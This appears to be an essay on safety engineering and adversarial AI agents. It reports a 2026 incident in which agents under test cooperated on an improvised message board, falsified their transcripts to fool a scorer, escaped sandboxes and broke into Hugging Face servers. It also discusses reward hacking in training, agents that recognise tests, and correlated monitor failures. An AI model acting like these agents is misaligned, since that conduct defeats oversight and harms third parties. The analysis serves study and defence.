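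Some pairs were far worse than that. One Virginia program failed on 323 tests, and one Irvine program failed on all 323 of them, although it failed on fewer than one test in a thousand overall. Multiplying their failure rates gives an expected 0.3 joint failures in a million tests. If these two programs had been safeguards, somebody looking for an input that defeated both would have needed about 3,100 random tries on average, not the 3.3 million expected from multiplying the rates. Most pairs across the two universities never failed together, so an engineer who picked two programs at random might have avoided this problem.

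The students made similar mistakes in similar places. For example, the program had to determine whether three points lay on a straight line. A programmer can do this by checking whether the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the same case. Two of the resulting programs failed 231 and 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson found that about half of all the faults involved two or more programs. They suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, or that testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones.

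Voting still helped. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, written about five years later, reports an average failure rate of 0.0007 for single programs and 0.00004 for groups of three, which is about 18 times lower. If the programs had failed independently, the rate for groups of three would have been about one in a million.

Knight and Leveson's critics, mainly Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and his former students, objected that the programmers had worked too casually and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Avizienis also pointed to a UCLA study in which identical faults were rare. Knight and Leveson replied that different faults can still make programs fail on the same input, and that the UCLA study had not tested whether programs failed independently. A NASA-led group then ran that test on 20 programs that teams had developed by a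 method close to UCLA's, and also rejected independence. This seems a good answer to the critics, but it does not show how large the effect would be elsewhere. Knight and Leveson themselves warned that their result, from programs of at most about 1,000 lines, might not extend to other applications.

Safety engineers do address failures that share a cause. Knight and Leveson note that hardware designers search for common causes of failure and change their designs to remove them. Computer science lecturers also teach the problem. A University of Washington slide includes the warning that extra versions of a program may bring an additive benefit but not a multiplicative one. In *Risks of Computers*, a lecture at Columbia University, Bellovin (2016) explains that faulty specifications and standardised teaching lead programmers to make the same mistakes. He also contrasts an independent failure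 with one that had a shared cause. During a test of the space shuttle Enterprise, vibration broke a solder joint in one computer, and the other three kept working. In AT&T's telephone network in 1990, two calls in quick succession could crash a switch's processor and then its backup in the same way.

An opponent has a reason to look for such coincidences. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, the inputs that made several programs fail came up at random, about once in 800 tests. Somebody who knew that programmers tend to forget one of the two angles could have produced them on purpose. This may matter more now that language models have made it cheap to write many versions of a program, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). If one model writes all the versions, they might well share more mistakes than the 27 students' programs did, though that is a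 guess.

### Tests that the agent can recognise

Knight and Leveson could count failures because they ran a million tests. Engineers often have far fewer tests and no failures at all, and want to know how high the failure rate could still be. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of passing *n* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. They set this to 5% and solve for *p*. For 3,000 tests the answer is about 0.1%, so they can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than that. (Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives nearly the same result.)

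The calculation works well when the tests are representative and the system being tested cannot distinguish them from ordinary use. Each student's program had to pass 200 tests, which gives an upper bound of about 1.5% on its failure rate. The worst program later failed 9,656 times in a million, or just under 1%, which is within the bound.

Suppose instead that an agent recognises 90% of its tests and always behaves well in those. It passes all 3,000, but about 2,700 of the passes were certain in advance. Only the other 300 or so are evidence of how it behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it, so the bound on its failure rate in that situation rises to about 1%. If the agent recognises 99% of the tests, only 30 are informative and the bound is nearly 10%, and if it recognises all of them, the tests provide no bound.

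Engineers who knew that the figure was 90% could run 30,000 tests and recover the original bound. But they see only a list of passes, which doesn't show which tests the agent recognised. They would have to estimate the figure separately, and again for each new version of the agent.

The 300 remaining tests may also be unrepresentative. A test that offers the agent an unguarded route to the payment records is probably easier to recognise than one that asks for a routine repair. The agent might therefore recognise every test in which it had a chance to do harm, which would leave the engineers with 300 valid results about routine repairs and no valid evidence about the behaviour that worries them.

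However, recognising a test invalidates the calculation only if it changes the agent's behaviour. If the agent behaves as it would anywhere else, all 3,000 results count and the bound stays at 0.1%. Researchers have tried to measure both whether AI agents recognise tests and whether doing so changes their behaviour.

Testing has limits even without an opponent. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that statistical tests cannot establish the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs, and that experiments cannot justify assuming independent failures at those rates either. To show directly that no more than one random harmful plan in a million gets past all three safeguards, the company would need to try about three million such plans and have none get through. Measuring each safeguard's 1% failure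 rate and multiplying is much easier, but the engineers would then be assuming, without having checked, that the safeguards fail independently.

### Closing the most-used route

Past frequencies can mislead engineers in a different way when they decide what to protect. Suppose a harmful change can reach the payment records by two routes, causing a loss of 100 either way, and the company can afford to close only one. In the past, 90% of harmful changes came by the first route and 10% by the second. If this pattern continues, closing the first route leaves an expected loss of 10 and closing the second leaves 90, so the engineers sensibly close the first.

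An opponent who sees what they have done takes the second route, so the old frequencies no longer apply and the loss is 100.

The company could toss a coin in secret to decide which route to close. Each route would then have an even chance of being open, so the expected loss would be 50 whichever one the opponent chose. If the company closes the first route with probability *q*, an opponent who can work out *q* will pick the route that is more likely to be open. The expected loss is then 100 times the larger of *q* and 1 − *q*, which is smallest when *q* is one half. A company that matched its odds to the records and closed the first route 90% of the time would expect to lose 90.

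The coin helps only if the agent cannot see how it landed. An agent that can read the system's settings can look up which route is open. The coin also does worse against ordinary accidents, raising the expected loss from 10 to 50. If a company closes the first route, its expected loss is 10 + 90*w*, where *w* is the chance that it faces an opponent who will see which route it closed. If it uses the coin and keeps the result secret, its expected loss is 50 whatever it faces. The coin is therefore better only if *w* is above 4/9, or about 44%. Engineers who always plan for an opponent can give up a good deal of protection against accidents.

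### The dispute over terrorism risk

Risk analysts have argued about this problem in connection with terrorism. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) used probabilistic risk assessment, a family of methods first developed for engineered systems, to assess the danger from the deliberate release of 28 biological threats. Its analysts divided an attack into a sequence of events, including the terrorists' choices, and asked experts how probable each event was. According to the National Academies, they calculated risk by multiplying the probability of each scenario by its consequences.

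A National Research Council committee reviewed the work in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) and objected to how it represented terrorists. The committee argued that analysts can reasonably treat a natural disaster as a random event, but terrorists watch the defences and adjust their tactics to exploit any evident weakness. The probability that they choose a particular attack should therefore be "an output of analysis, not an input". Partly for this reason, and partly because of other problems, including mathematical errors and needless complexity, the committee advised against using the assessment for decisions until DHS had corrected it.

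Other critics made related points. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, argued that this popular formula can lead officials to spend their defence budgets badly. Parnell, Smith and Moxley (2009), in *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis*, proposed a model in which the defender acts first, the attacker responds, and the defender then reacts to the attack. This agreement carries less weight because Parnell had chaired the committee, and Gerald Brown, who later wrote a paper with Cox, had been a member.

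*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives two hypothetical examples of attackers who respond to a defender's forecast. In the first, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who has seen the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they may be too hard. He chooses the middle one, which makes the ranking wrong. In the second, an attacker who is unsure of his own judgement attempts whichever attack the defender considers most likely to succeed. The defender's forecast then comes true whatever it is, so a random ranking would have been just as accurate.

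Keeping the ranking secret does not solve the problem, since an attacker can do his own research. Brown and Cox give an example in which attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has 60%. A successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can either protect heavily against one attack, which saves 900,000 lives if that attack succeeds, or more lightly against both, which saves 800,000 in either case. Since B looks better for the attacker, a conventional analysis recommends protecting heavily against B.

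But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, in which case he uses it. Otherwise he uses A, which works 30% of the time. Protecting only against B saves an expected 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives. Protecting against both saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000. The experts' probabilities were good given what the defender knew, but they led to the wrong choice because the attacker was going to learn more before acting, as an agent does when it examines plans in advance.

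Brown and Cox also explain when the conventional answer is right. If the research can only move B's chance of success to 40% or 80%, and A's to 25% or 35%, the attacker will prefer B whatever he discovers. The defender should then protect heavily against B.

DHS (2008) defended its assessment in a technical review of the committee's draft. It said that intelligence analysts had discussed the terrorists' aims and decisions before estimating probabilities, so the probabilities already reflected an intelligent opponent. It also said that experts were divided over the committee's view, and that some thought an analysis of terrorism without probabilistic methods would have serious shortcomings. A simpler decision analysis that DHS ran in parallel reportedly agreed with 75% to 80% of the assessment's priorities. This agreement gives the results some support, but less if both analyses relied on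 the same assumptions about the terrorists.

DHS was right that an expert can express an opponent's reasoning as a probability, but that probability holds only for the defences the expert had in mind. In the example of the two routes, 10% is a good estimate for the second route while both are open, but the probability that a watchful opponent takes it rises to 100% once the first is closed. Analysts can still use probabilities if they ask experts for new ones each time they consider a different defence, which is close to what the committee wanted. The committee considered probability theory suited to the task and recommended other models in addition to event trees. Engineering students who understand conditional probability already know the mathematics for this.

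DHS had a stronger objection to the committee's alternative models, some of which assume that terrorists know which choices will do the most damage. DHS replied that a biological attack involves many complex steps, and that even the US government, with its elaborate models, could not always predict the consequences. A defender who assumes a perfectly informed attacker may prepare for the worst case and neglect likelier ones.

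Later analysts have tried to address both objections. *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* models intelligent opponents without assuming that each side knows the other's payoffs and probabilities, as classical game theory does. Engineers using this approach for the repair agent would treat what the agent knows as uncertain too. They would estimate the probability that the agent can read the system's settings and how well it can predict the manager, then work out which route it would probably take under each defence they could afford.

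## Do AI agents behave like opponents?

People disagree about whether AI agents are opponents at all. The terrorists in the bioterrorism assessment certainly were, and analysts argued only about how to model them. The critics of safety-engineering courses claim that capable agents may work against the safeguards. Some researchers support this claim with a general argument about optimization, and an incident in July 2026 involving about 1,200 agents produced a lot of evidence to test it against.

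### What a strong search will find

*ai safety mindset* argues that an AI system can behave like an opponent even if it does not start out hostile. Designers who tell a system to maximise some quantity and expect good behaviour are assuming that no bad behaviour would score higher. But the system searches possibilities the designers never considered. If one of these is harmful and scores higher, a strong enough search will find it, much as a determined attacker finds the flaw in a cipher.

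The article's main example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which chooses whatever actions maximise a numerical reward signal. Hutter imagined that AIXI's makers would train it to do what they wanted by controlling this signal. His student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI could get more reward by taking control of the signal itself. AIXI would then be doing exactly what its specification says, not malfunctioning.

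The article also compares bridges with ciphers. A bridge engineer needs to find one design that stays up, while a cryptographer needs a design that survives every attack opponents can think of, which is harder to achieve and to confirm. The article suggests that AI designers are closer to the cryptographer's position, because the system will search for exceptions to their assumptions.

But the remedy is different because AI developers, unlike security engineers, are building the thing they are worried about. According to the article, their first line of defence should be a system that doesn't want to hurt anyone or get around the safeguards. A concrete bunker laced with explosives might be a sensible backup, but developers should not plan to outwit a system much cleverer than they are.

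### Does training fight back?

Many researchers in AI alignment, the attempt to give AI systems the goals their developers intend, doubt the comparison with security. According to *Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial*, an essay that defends the comparison, their main objection is that there is no adversary.

The objectors argue that training an AI system differs from defending a computer network because training does not "think back". If a filter stops 99% of new attacks on a network, attackers study the filter and concentrate on the remaining 1%, and before long it stops almost nothing. But if a training technique gives an AI system good values 99% of the time, it should go on working 99% of the time. Training works by gradient descent, a procedure that repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a model to improve its score, and gradient descent does not adapt to defeat the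 technique. The objectors add that when a user tricks a chatbot into breaking its rules, the ingenuity comes from the user, and the chatbot isn't trying to trick itself.

The objectors concede that if training did produce a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with its developers' goals, that AI would behave like an intelligent opponent and the security mindset would be appropriate. They want to avoid creating one, which is also the first aim of *ai safety mindset*. The two sides disagree about how likely training is to go wrong and whether a security engineer's habits help to prevent it.

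A commenter on *ai safety mindset* distinguished two problems. In the first, developers train a system to pursue X and are unhappy when it succeeds, as with AIXI's reward. In the second, they train a system to pursue X and get one that pursues Y, which happened to coincide with X during training. The commenter accepted that both problems were real but thought the article had merely asserted that they resembled facing an intelligent adversary. Someone replied that a sufficiently advanced system pursuing Y might deliberately pretend to pursue X. Its developers would then be like a cryptographer who has fixed every known hole and can't tell how many are left.

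*Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* tries to show that training can be adversarial even if the system isn't deceiving anyone. Developers always rely on assumptions, such as that a system cannot learn a certain bad behaviour from its training. If such an assumption is true, they are safe however capable the system becomes. If it is false, a better learner is more likely to discover the behaviour, so the developers would be better off with a worse one. The essay calls this conflict adversarial even though nobody intends harm.

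For example, developers might reward a programming system for good code and penalise any vulnerabilities they find. Eventually it writes a vulnerability they can't detect and receives full reward. This encourages it to write vulnerabilities that they miss, although it never intended to fool them.

A reader of the essay objected that false assumptions are also dangerous in nuclear reactors and aircraft control systems, which don't understand anything. The reader added that an intelligent system might notice a false assumption and do nothing about it, or even tell people. Both points seem right. The essay gives a good reason to expect that gaps in a training scheme will matter more as systems become more capable, but it does not show that those systems will oppose their developers.

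Both sides accept that a strong search for a high score can find ways past safeguards. This may be enough for the critics of safety-engineering courses, because adversarial optimization requires only a search for such ways. The two sides disagree about how real agents behave, specifically whether training usually produces a system with conflicting goals of its own, and whether a system that discovers a gap will use it.

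### Three explanations for a forbidden action

If the software-repair agent opens payment records it was supposed to leave alone, the test or task may have been misconfigured. Perhaps nobody told the agent to stay away, or the job was impossible without the records. Another explanation is reward hacking, in which the agent knows the limits but crosses them to get a passing result. The most worrying explanation is that the agent has a lasting goal opposed to its overseers, such as keeping access that they would take away, and used the repair to pursue it.

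These explanations imply different behaviour. If the task was at fault, correcting it should end the behaviour. A reward hacker should aim at whatever determines its score, and stop attempting a break-in that doesn't help. An agent with a lasting opposed goal should hide from the people who could stop it and continue even when there is no score to gain. More than one explanation can apply, since a badly designed task often gives an agent its reason to cheat.

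### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought, which are the working notes a model writes before it acts. Their claims about what an agent believed or wanted are usually based on these notes.

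The test was ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can attack software. Each task gives the agent a program with a known weakness. To prove that the attack worked, the agent must retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. Under the instructions, only the specified weakness counted. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity to measure the models' full ability. It ran the agents in sandboxes, environments meant to isolate them from each other and from the internet.

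OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help in a software service that the agents' sandboxes shared. Other agents found the request and replied. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using the service as a message board, and eventually about 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files.

The agents soon worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags, so they could produce the right answer to any task without attacking anything. But they had read the benchmark's paper and expected a scorer to examine their transcripts and reject flags obtained by cheating, so hundreds of them worked on ways to fool the scorer. Some tried to substitute easier targets, some to falsify their own records, and some to find out how the scoring worked. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort, and about 700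 agents took part.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories by the time Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity until 19 July. The agents were trying to fool a transcript check that OpenAI had never set up, so they could have got full marks on 8 July by submitting the flags they had worked out.

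Wijk and colleagues had AI analysts classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
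| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Wijk and colleagues judged that about 60 of the 100 agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer and about 30 mainly wanted solutions or records, though they did not have time to check these classifications closely. OpenAI puts more emphasis on stolen answers, saying that the agents were looking to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues' account fits the circumstances better, since many agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution.

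### How much was the test to blame?

ExploitGym gave the agents good reason to cheat. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be attacked in the intended way. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong concluded that developers should stop using ExploitGym immediately.

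OpenAI adds that the agents lacked the instructions and controls it gives its commercial products. In an evaluation OpenAI built after the incident, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the product's system prompt and surrounding software. This suggests that the set-up strongly affects how the models behave, although OpenAI stands to benefit from that finding.

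Still, the bad test explains why the agents were tempted to cheat better than it explains why they hacked Hugging Face, and it doesn't excuse the hack. The agents often wrote that their actions were outside the task. In the transcripts the investigators checked for this, no agent concluded that the hack was part of the test. One noted that it had permission to attack only the target server. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but decided to continue because the task was impossible and its peers were taking part.

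Wijk and colleagues found that ethical doubts rarely limited what the agents did, though a few agents held back. One recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. Another asked the message board whether to email the owner of a private dataset for access, and a third vetoed the plan as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). That third agent had itself found working Hugging Face credentials and posted them for the others.

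Similar behaviour had appeared before these tests. In May, during training, an agent could not reach the online files it needed for a spreadsheet, so it tried to break into the shared software service. A few days later, another agent left a note in that service asking other agents for a missing file. In another exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way into where OpenAI kept the original, copied the answer, and received a reward. OpenAI's later review found that cheating increased over the training runs behind the incident. Replacing ExploitGym would therefore have removed this opportunity to cheat, but the agents would probably still have had the tendency.

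The training record also complicates the objection that training, unlike an opponent, does not reason about how to defeat safeguards. Gradient descent reinforced cheating that earned a reward, even though it had no plan to defeat OpenAI's rules. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has seen, but agents can still learn from those it missed. Training that blocks nearly all cheating may therefore produce an agent that is good at the kinds it fails to block.

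### Cheating for the score, and for other agents

Reward hacking fits most of the evidence. The agents' main projects and their dishonesty all concerned the score. At least 20% of the agents in the transcripts showed clear interest in altering their records. About 7% succeeded at least once in falsifying a transcript, though every case the investigators found was a small and obvious trial. Whenever the agents explained why they wanted to alter the record, they wrote about the automated scorer rather than people. They also made no apparent effort to disguise their chains of thought, which a scorer with full access could have read.

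OpenAI likewise found little evidence that the agents tried to thwart human reviewers. In his own summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. As an example of the most severe cases, he describes an agent that submitted a malicious code change with a misleading description.

An automated scorer is one of the overseers' tools. If the agents had fooled it, OpenAI would have formed a false belief about how well its models could attack software, and the agents would have benefited. This would have been deception even if no agent was thinking of a human reader. The 66 agents that wanted shared infrastructure or credentials were arguably seeking power too, in the limited sense of collecting access that could help with many tasks.

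The agents also behaved differently from the one in the calculation on recognised tests, which behaves well when it knows somebody is watching. These agents knew they were taking a test, and knowing this gave them a scorer to attack.

Some agents risked their own scores to help others, which reward hacking explains poorly because an agent that cared only about its own score would have had little reason to do so. For example, the group needed agents to end their runs early and submit so that it could find out how the scoring worked. Other agents recruited volunteers and pressed the reluctant ones to go through with it. Many of the volunteers had little to lose because they thought the scorer would disqualify them anyway, but one still had a very large budget.

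OpenAI suggests that the agents cooperated because they generalised from training in which they used an official tool to work together. This seems plausible, and it would mean that a useful habit had spread to a setting where nobody wanted it. Cooperation also made the search much more effective. A designer who considered only what one agent could find out in its sandbox would have badly underestimated what hundreds could find out by sharing results. Of the 533 agents that had used the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined in.

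### Is there evidence of a lasting opposed goal?

Some of the agents' behaviour looks like that of a persistent opponent. Agents had gained control of the shared service, and their activity had caused an outage. In early July, OpenAI replaced the service, blocked the known routes, and erased the messages. It resumed testing on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found a new way to communicate. The agent that started the main message board also passed its notes to another agent with the same task and a larger budget, so the project could continue after its run ended.

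A learned habit can explain this even if the agents had no lasting opposed goal. Agents were already using improvised message boards when OpenAI trained the research model behind most of the activity, so a new group of agents might look for one again without any plan connecting them to the old group. The agent that inherited the notes also appeared to lose interest in Hugging Face when the attack produced nothing useful about the scoring or the target programs, as one would expect of a reward hacker. However, its transcript ended soon afterwards, and it may have run out of budget.

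However, the investigation was not well suited to detecting a lasting opposed goal. OpenAI had withdrawn the research model, so Wijk and colleagues could not run new experiments on it. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. They also had to leave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. These copies often adopted the point of view of the agents they read about, and in one case the analysis did not make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive.

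The investigators acknowledge that they could not rule out deliberate deception by their AI analysts. Readers on LessWrong objected that this method would fail if the models were scheming together. Some also objected to OpenAI's right to redact the report, though the investigators state that they disclose every redaction important to their conclusions. The evidence supports reward hacking, provoked by impossible tasks and amplified by cooperation. There is little sign of a lasting opposed goal, but the investigators might have missed a well-hidden one.

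The incident is still worrying. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity, calls it a major warning shot and possibly the last. The agents did not need to hate Hugging Face, or even care about it, to damage it considerably.

### How far beyond one incident?

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's statement that Anthropic, another AI developer, had described similar cases of agents escaping sandboxes to cheat on tasks. METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. Wijk and colleagues also mention reports that other companies' agents improvised message boards. The behaviour is therefore not limited to one unreleased model.

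These reports are much weaker evidence of how common the behavior is. Companies can count only the incidents they notice, and a list of incidents leaves out the runs in which nothing happened. Even in the July tests, most of the tens of thousands of agents never joined the message board, though some may not have found it. METR wants companies to log such cases systematically and to investigate what motives led to the most serious ones and what training produced those motives. Without such investigations, it would be hard to tell whether similar actions in two companies' tests had the same cause.

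### Which cases must students be ready for?

Safety engineers are familiar with misconfigured tests. An analyst using STPA could have asked what an agent would do if it had no legitimate way to finish its task, and what else the shared service allowed it to do. Students need this training because impossible tasks and an overlooked communication channel contributed a great deal to the incident.

Students also need to expect reward hacking, which is the strongest reason to add material to a safety-engineering course. When OpenAI closed old routes, the agents looked for new ones, shared what they learned, and tried to falsify the evidence that a scorer would use. An engineer who had fixed every fault found in early July would still have needed to consider what the agents would try next.

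The case for teaching about lasting opposed goals rests instead on the possible harm and on how hard such a goal would be to detect; this incident gives it little direct support. Students should learn what would count as evidence of such a goal, including concealment from people and persistence when there is no score to gain. They should also learn that repairing the test may stop a reward hacker but would only remove one opportunity for an agent with a lasting opposed goal. A course that treated every forbidden action as proof of a hidden plan would prepare students badly for most recorded cases.

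Recognising early whether unexpected activity is a fault or a search has practical value. On 27 June, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged agents scanning the research network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and saw that the agents were using the shared service as a message board, but advised that the test did not need to be stopped. OpenAI says that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. Someone who saw the scanning as a fault would want to know whether it had damaged anything, while someone who expected a search would also have asked what the agents were looking for and who else was reading the messages.

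## Does security engineering already teach how to deal with an intelligent opponent?

Defenders of safety-engineering courses can reply to critics that teachers could borrow material on intelligent opponents from security engineering. Security engineers have faced such opponents for decades and are used to treating unexpected activity as a search for weaknesses. Fault-tolerant computing, which is closer to safety engineering, also has relevant material, since its designers were already planning for components that give false information in the early 1980s. But these engineers did not have AI agents in mind, and several of their methods work less well against an opponent that can run many copies of itself.

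### Generals who lie

In their 1982 paper *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport, Shostak and Pease asked how a computer system can stay reliable when one of its components sends conflicting information to the others. Engineers now call this a Byzantine fault, a term that covers any behavior by a faulty component.

The three researchers pictured the components as generals camped around an enemy city who can communicate only by messenger. A commander orders his lieutenants to attack or retreat, but some generals, possibly including the commander, are traitors. All the loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent.

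Three generals cannot guarantee that they will agree on a plan if one of them is a traitor. Suppose the commander tells Lieutenant 1 to attack, but Lieutenant 2 reports that the commander told him to retreat. Lieutenant 1 cannot tell whether Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander gave two different orders, because he receives the same messages in both cases. He has to attack, because the commander may be loyal. By the same reasoning, a loyal Lieutenant 2 who is ordered to retreat must retreat, whatever Lieutenant 1 tells him. A treacherous commander can therefore make one lieutenant attack and the other retreat by sending them different orders.

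Adding a fourth general solves the problem. The commander sends his order to three lieutenants, and each lieutenant tells the other two what he received. Each then follows the majority of the three orders he has heard.

- Suppose Lieutenant 3 is the traitor and the commander orders an attack. Lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the commander and again from Lieutenant 2, so he attacks whatever Lieutenant 3 claims. Lieutenant 2 does the same.
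- Suppose the commander is the traitor and sends "attack" to two lieutenants and "retreat" to the third. The lieutenants are all loyal and pass on what they received. Each ends up with two orders to attack and one to retreat, so they all attack.

In general, a system needs at least 3*f* + 1 components to tolerate *f* that behave arbitrarily, so it needs at least seven to tolerate two and ten to tolerate three. Lamport and colleagues proved this by contradiction. If a smaller system could tolerate *f* such components, then three components could each simulate about a third of that system and tolerate one among them that behaves arbitrarily, which is impossible.

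The rule changes if the generals sign their messages with signatures nobody can forge. A lieutenant can then prove what order he received, and the loyal generals can reach agreement however many traitors there are. Designers can easily make signatures that a randomly malfunctioning processor would almost never forge, but they need cryptography if a "malicious intelligence" is guiding the processor. This is the same difference as between Alice's checksum and her authentication code, but here it appears in a paper about reliability.

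A Byzantine fault can occur without malice. In May 2008, while NASA was loading fuel for a space shuttle mission, one of the shuttle's four control computers began to disagree with the other three. Three seconds later another split off, and during troubleshooting the last two disagreed as well. Driscoll explains in *Murphy Was an Optimist* that none of the computers was faulty. A diode had cracked in a box that sent messages to all four, and the distorted signal looked different to different receivers. Driscoll recommends that teams doing failure mode analysis include sceptics and "pathological thinkers" to counterbalance the designers' optimism. This advice, which he reached by studying broken hardware, is close to the security mindset.

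So students can learn to plan for a lying component without leaving safety engineering. But agreement solves only part of the problem of deception. Suppose the software-repair agent reports to the testers, the security team and the manager. If it tells them different things, they can discover the inconsistency by comparing notes, but this won't help if it tells them all the same false thing. Lamport and colleagues acknowledge this limit for a faulty input device. Their method can ensure that every processor uses the same reading, but the reading may still be meaningless. A missile defence system therefore needs several radars, and the company needs evidence about the repair that doesn't come from the agent.

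Without signatures, the method also works only if fewer than a third of the components send false messages. In the July break-in at Hugging Face, more than half of the agents on the message board took part. Those agents were not voting on anything, and they were a small share of all the agents OpenAI had launched. Still, a designer could not safely have assumed that only a few would misbehave.

### Copies share their weaknesses

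In a draft textbook on computer security, Schneider (2007) argues that a system that tolerates Byzantine faults will not necessarily resist attacks. Methods for tolerating these faults concentrate on producing correct outputs on time and usually ignore secrecy, even though every extra copy of a system gives an attacker another place to steal a secret. They also assume that the failure of one copy is unlikely to affect another. This is reasonable for separate machines that break down by themselves, but an attack that works on one copy will probably work on the rest. Schneider concludes that straightforward replication helps a system tolerate faults but not attacks.

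An AI company could easily make this mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four AI monitors vote on each repair by a procedure that still works if one of them is wrong. Each has a 1% chance of passing a harmful repair. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that two or more pass the same harmful repair is about 0.06%. With ten monitors and a procedure that still works if three are wrong, the chance of failure falls to about two in a million. But if all the monitors run the same model and all pass the same harmful repairs, the chance is 1% with either four or ten monitors.

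Real copies would not be quite so alike, because two runs of one model can differ by chance or because they have seen different information. In July, a few agents refused to join an attack that hundreds of others joined. The company could also use monitors from several developers, which fits Schneider's advice to make an attack on one component less likely to succeed on another. But Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that separate authors can make the same mistakes, so the company would have to measure how often its monitors fail together.

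### Is a misbehaving agent a fault or an intruder?

Researchers on dependable computing have tried to fit accidents and attacks into one scheme. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues published the best-known version in 2004, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. They write that researchers in their field had realized that studying only nonmalicious faults addressed "only a part of the problem".

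In their terms, a fault causes an error, meaning that part of the system's state is wrong, and a failure occurs if the error makes the system deliver the wrong service. For the company with the repair agent, a missing check on payment records would be a fault, a wrong amount in a record would be an error, and charging a customer that amount would be a failure. Avižienis and colleagues classify faults from eight viewpoints with two options each. This gives 256 combinations, of which they considered 31 likely. One viewpoint is whether somebody introduced the fault to cause harm. Malicious faults include trapdoors that a developer hides in a program and intrusions by administrators who exceed their rights. A student who learns the scheme, for example from the University of Pisa slides *Dependable and secure computing*, therefore learns that malice is one of the ordinary causes of failure.

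An agent that rewrites its tests is hard to place in this scheme. Avižienis and colleagues judge whether a human-made fault is malicious by the objectives of the developer and of the people who interact with the system. Nobody at the company wanted to cause harm, so the agent's behaviour looks like a nonmalicious development fault. But the agent also resembles an intruder, which they define as a malicious person or system, such as a corrupt insider, that attempts to exceed its authority. The agent exceeds its authority, although "malicious" may be the wrong word for a program that is only trying to pass its tests.

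The classification matters because it suggests a remedy. The company needs to correct the training that rewards cheating and also stop the agent from editing the tests. Engineers may do only the first if they see just a development fault, or only the second if they see just an intruder. Avižienis and colleagues predicted that some challenges to their scheme would come unexpectedly, perhaps as emergent properties like those of HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

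### Deliberate harm in safety standards

Two international standards also require safety engineers in industry to consider deliberate harm. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016*, a book chapter, reproduces the relevant clauses. IEC 61508 applies to electronic systems that keep equipment safe in many industries. Its 2010 edition requires engineers to look for hazards in all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, including "malevolent or unauthorised action". If such action is reasonably foreseeable, they "should" analyse the security threats, "should" being the word standards normally use for a recommendation. Under the stricter 2016 edition of IEC 61511, which covers process plants, engineers "shall" assess the security risks to a plant's safety systems, including intentional attacks.

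The word "unauthorised" is useful for AI agents because engineers do not have to decide whether the repair agent is malicious, or whose intentions count, to see that it has no authority to alter payment records.

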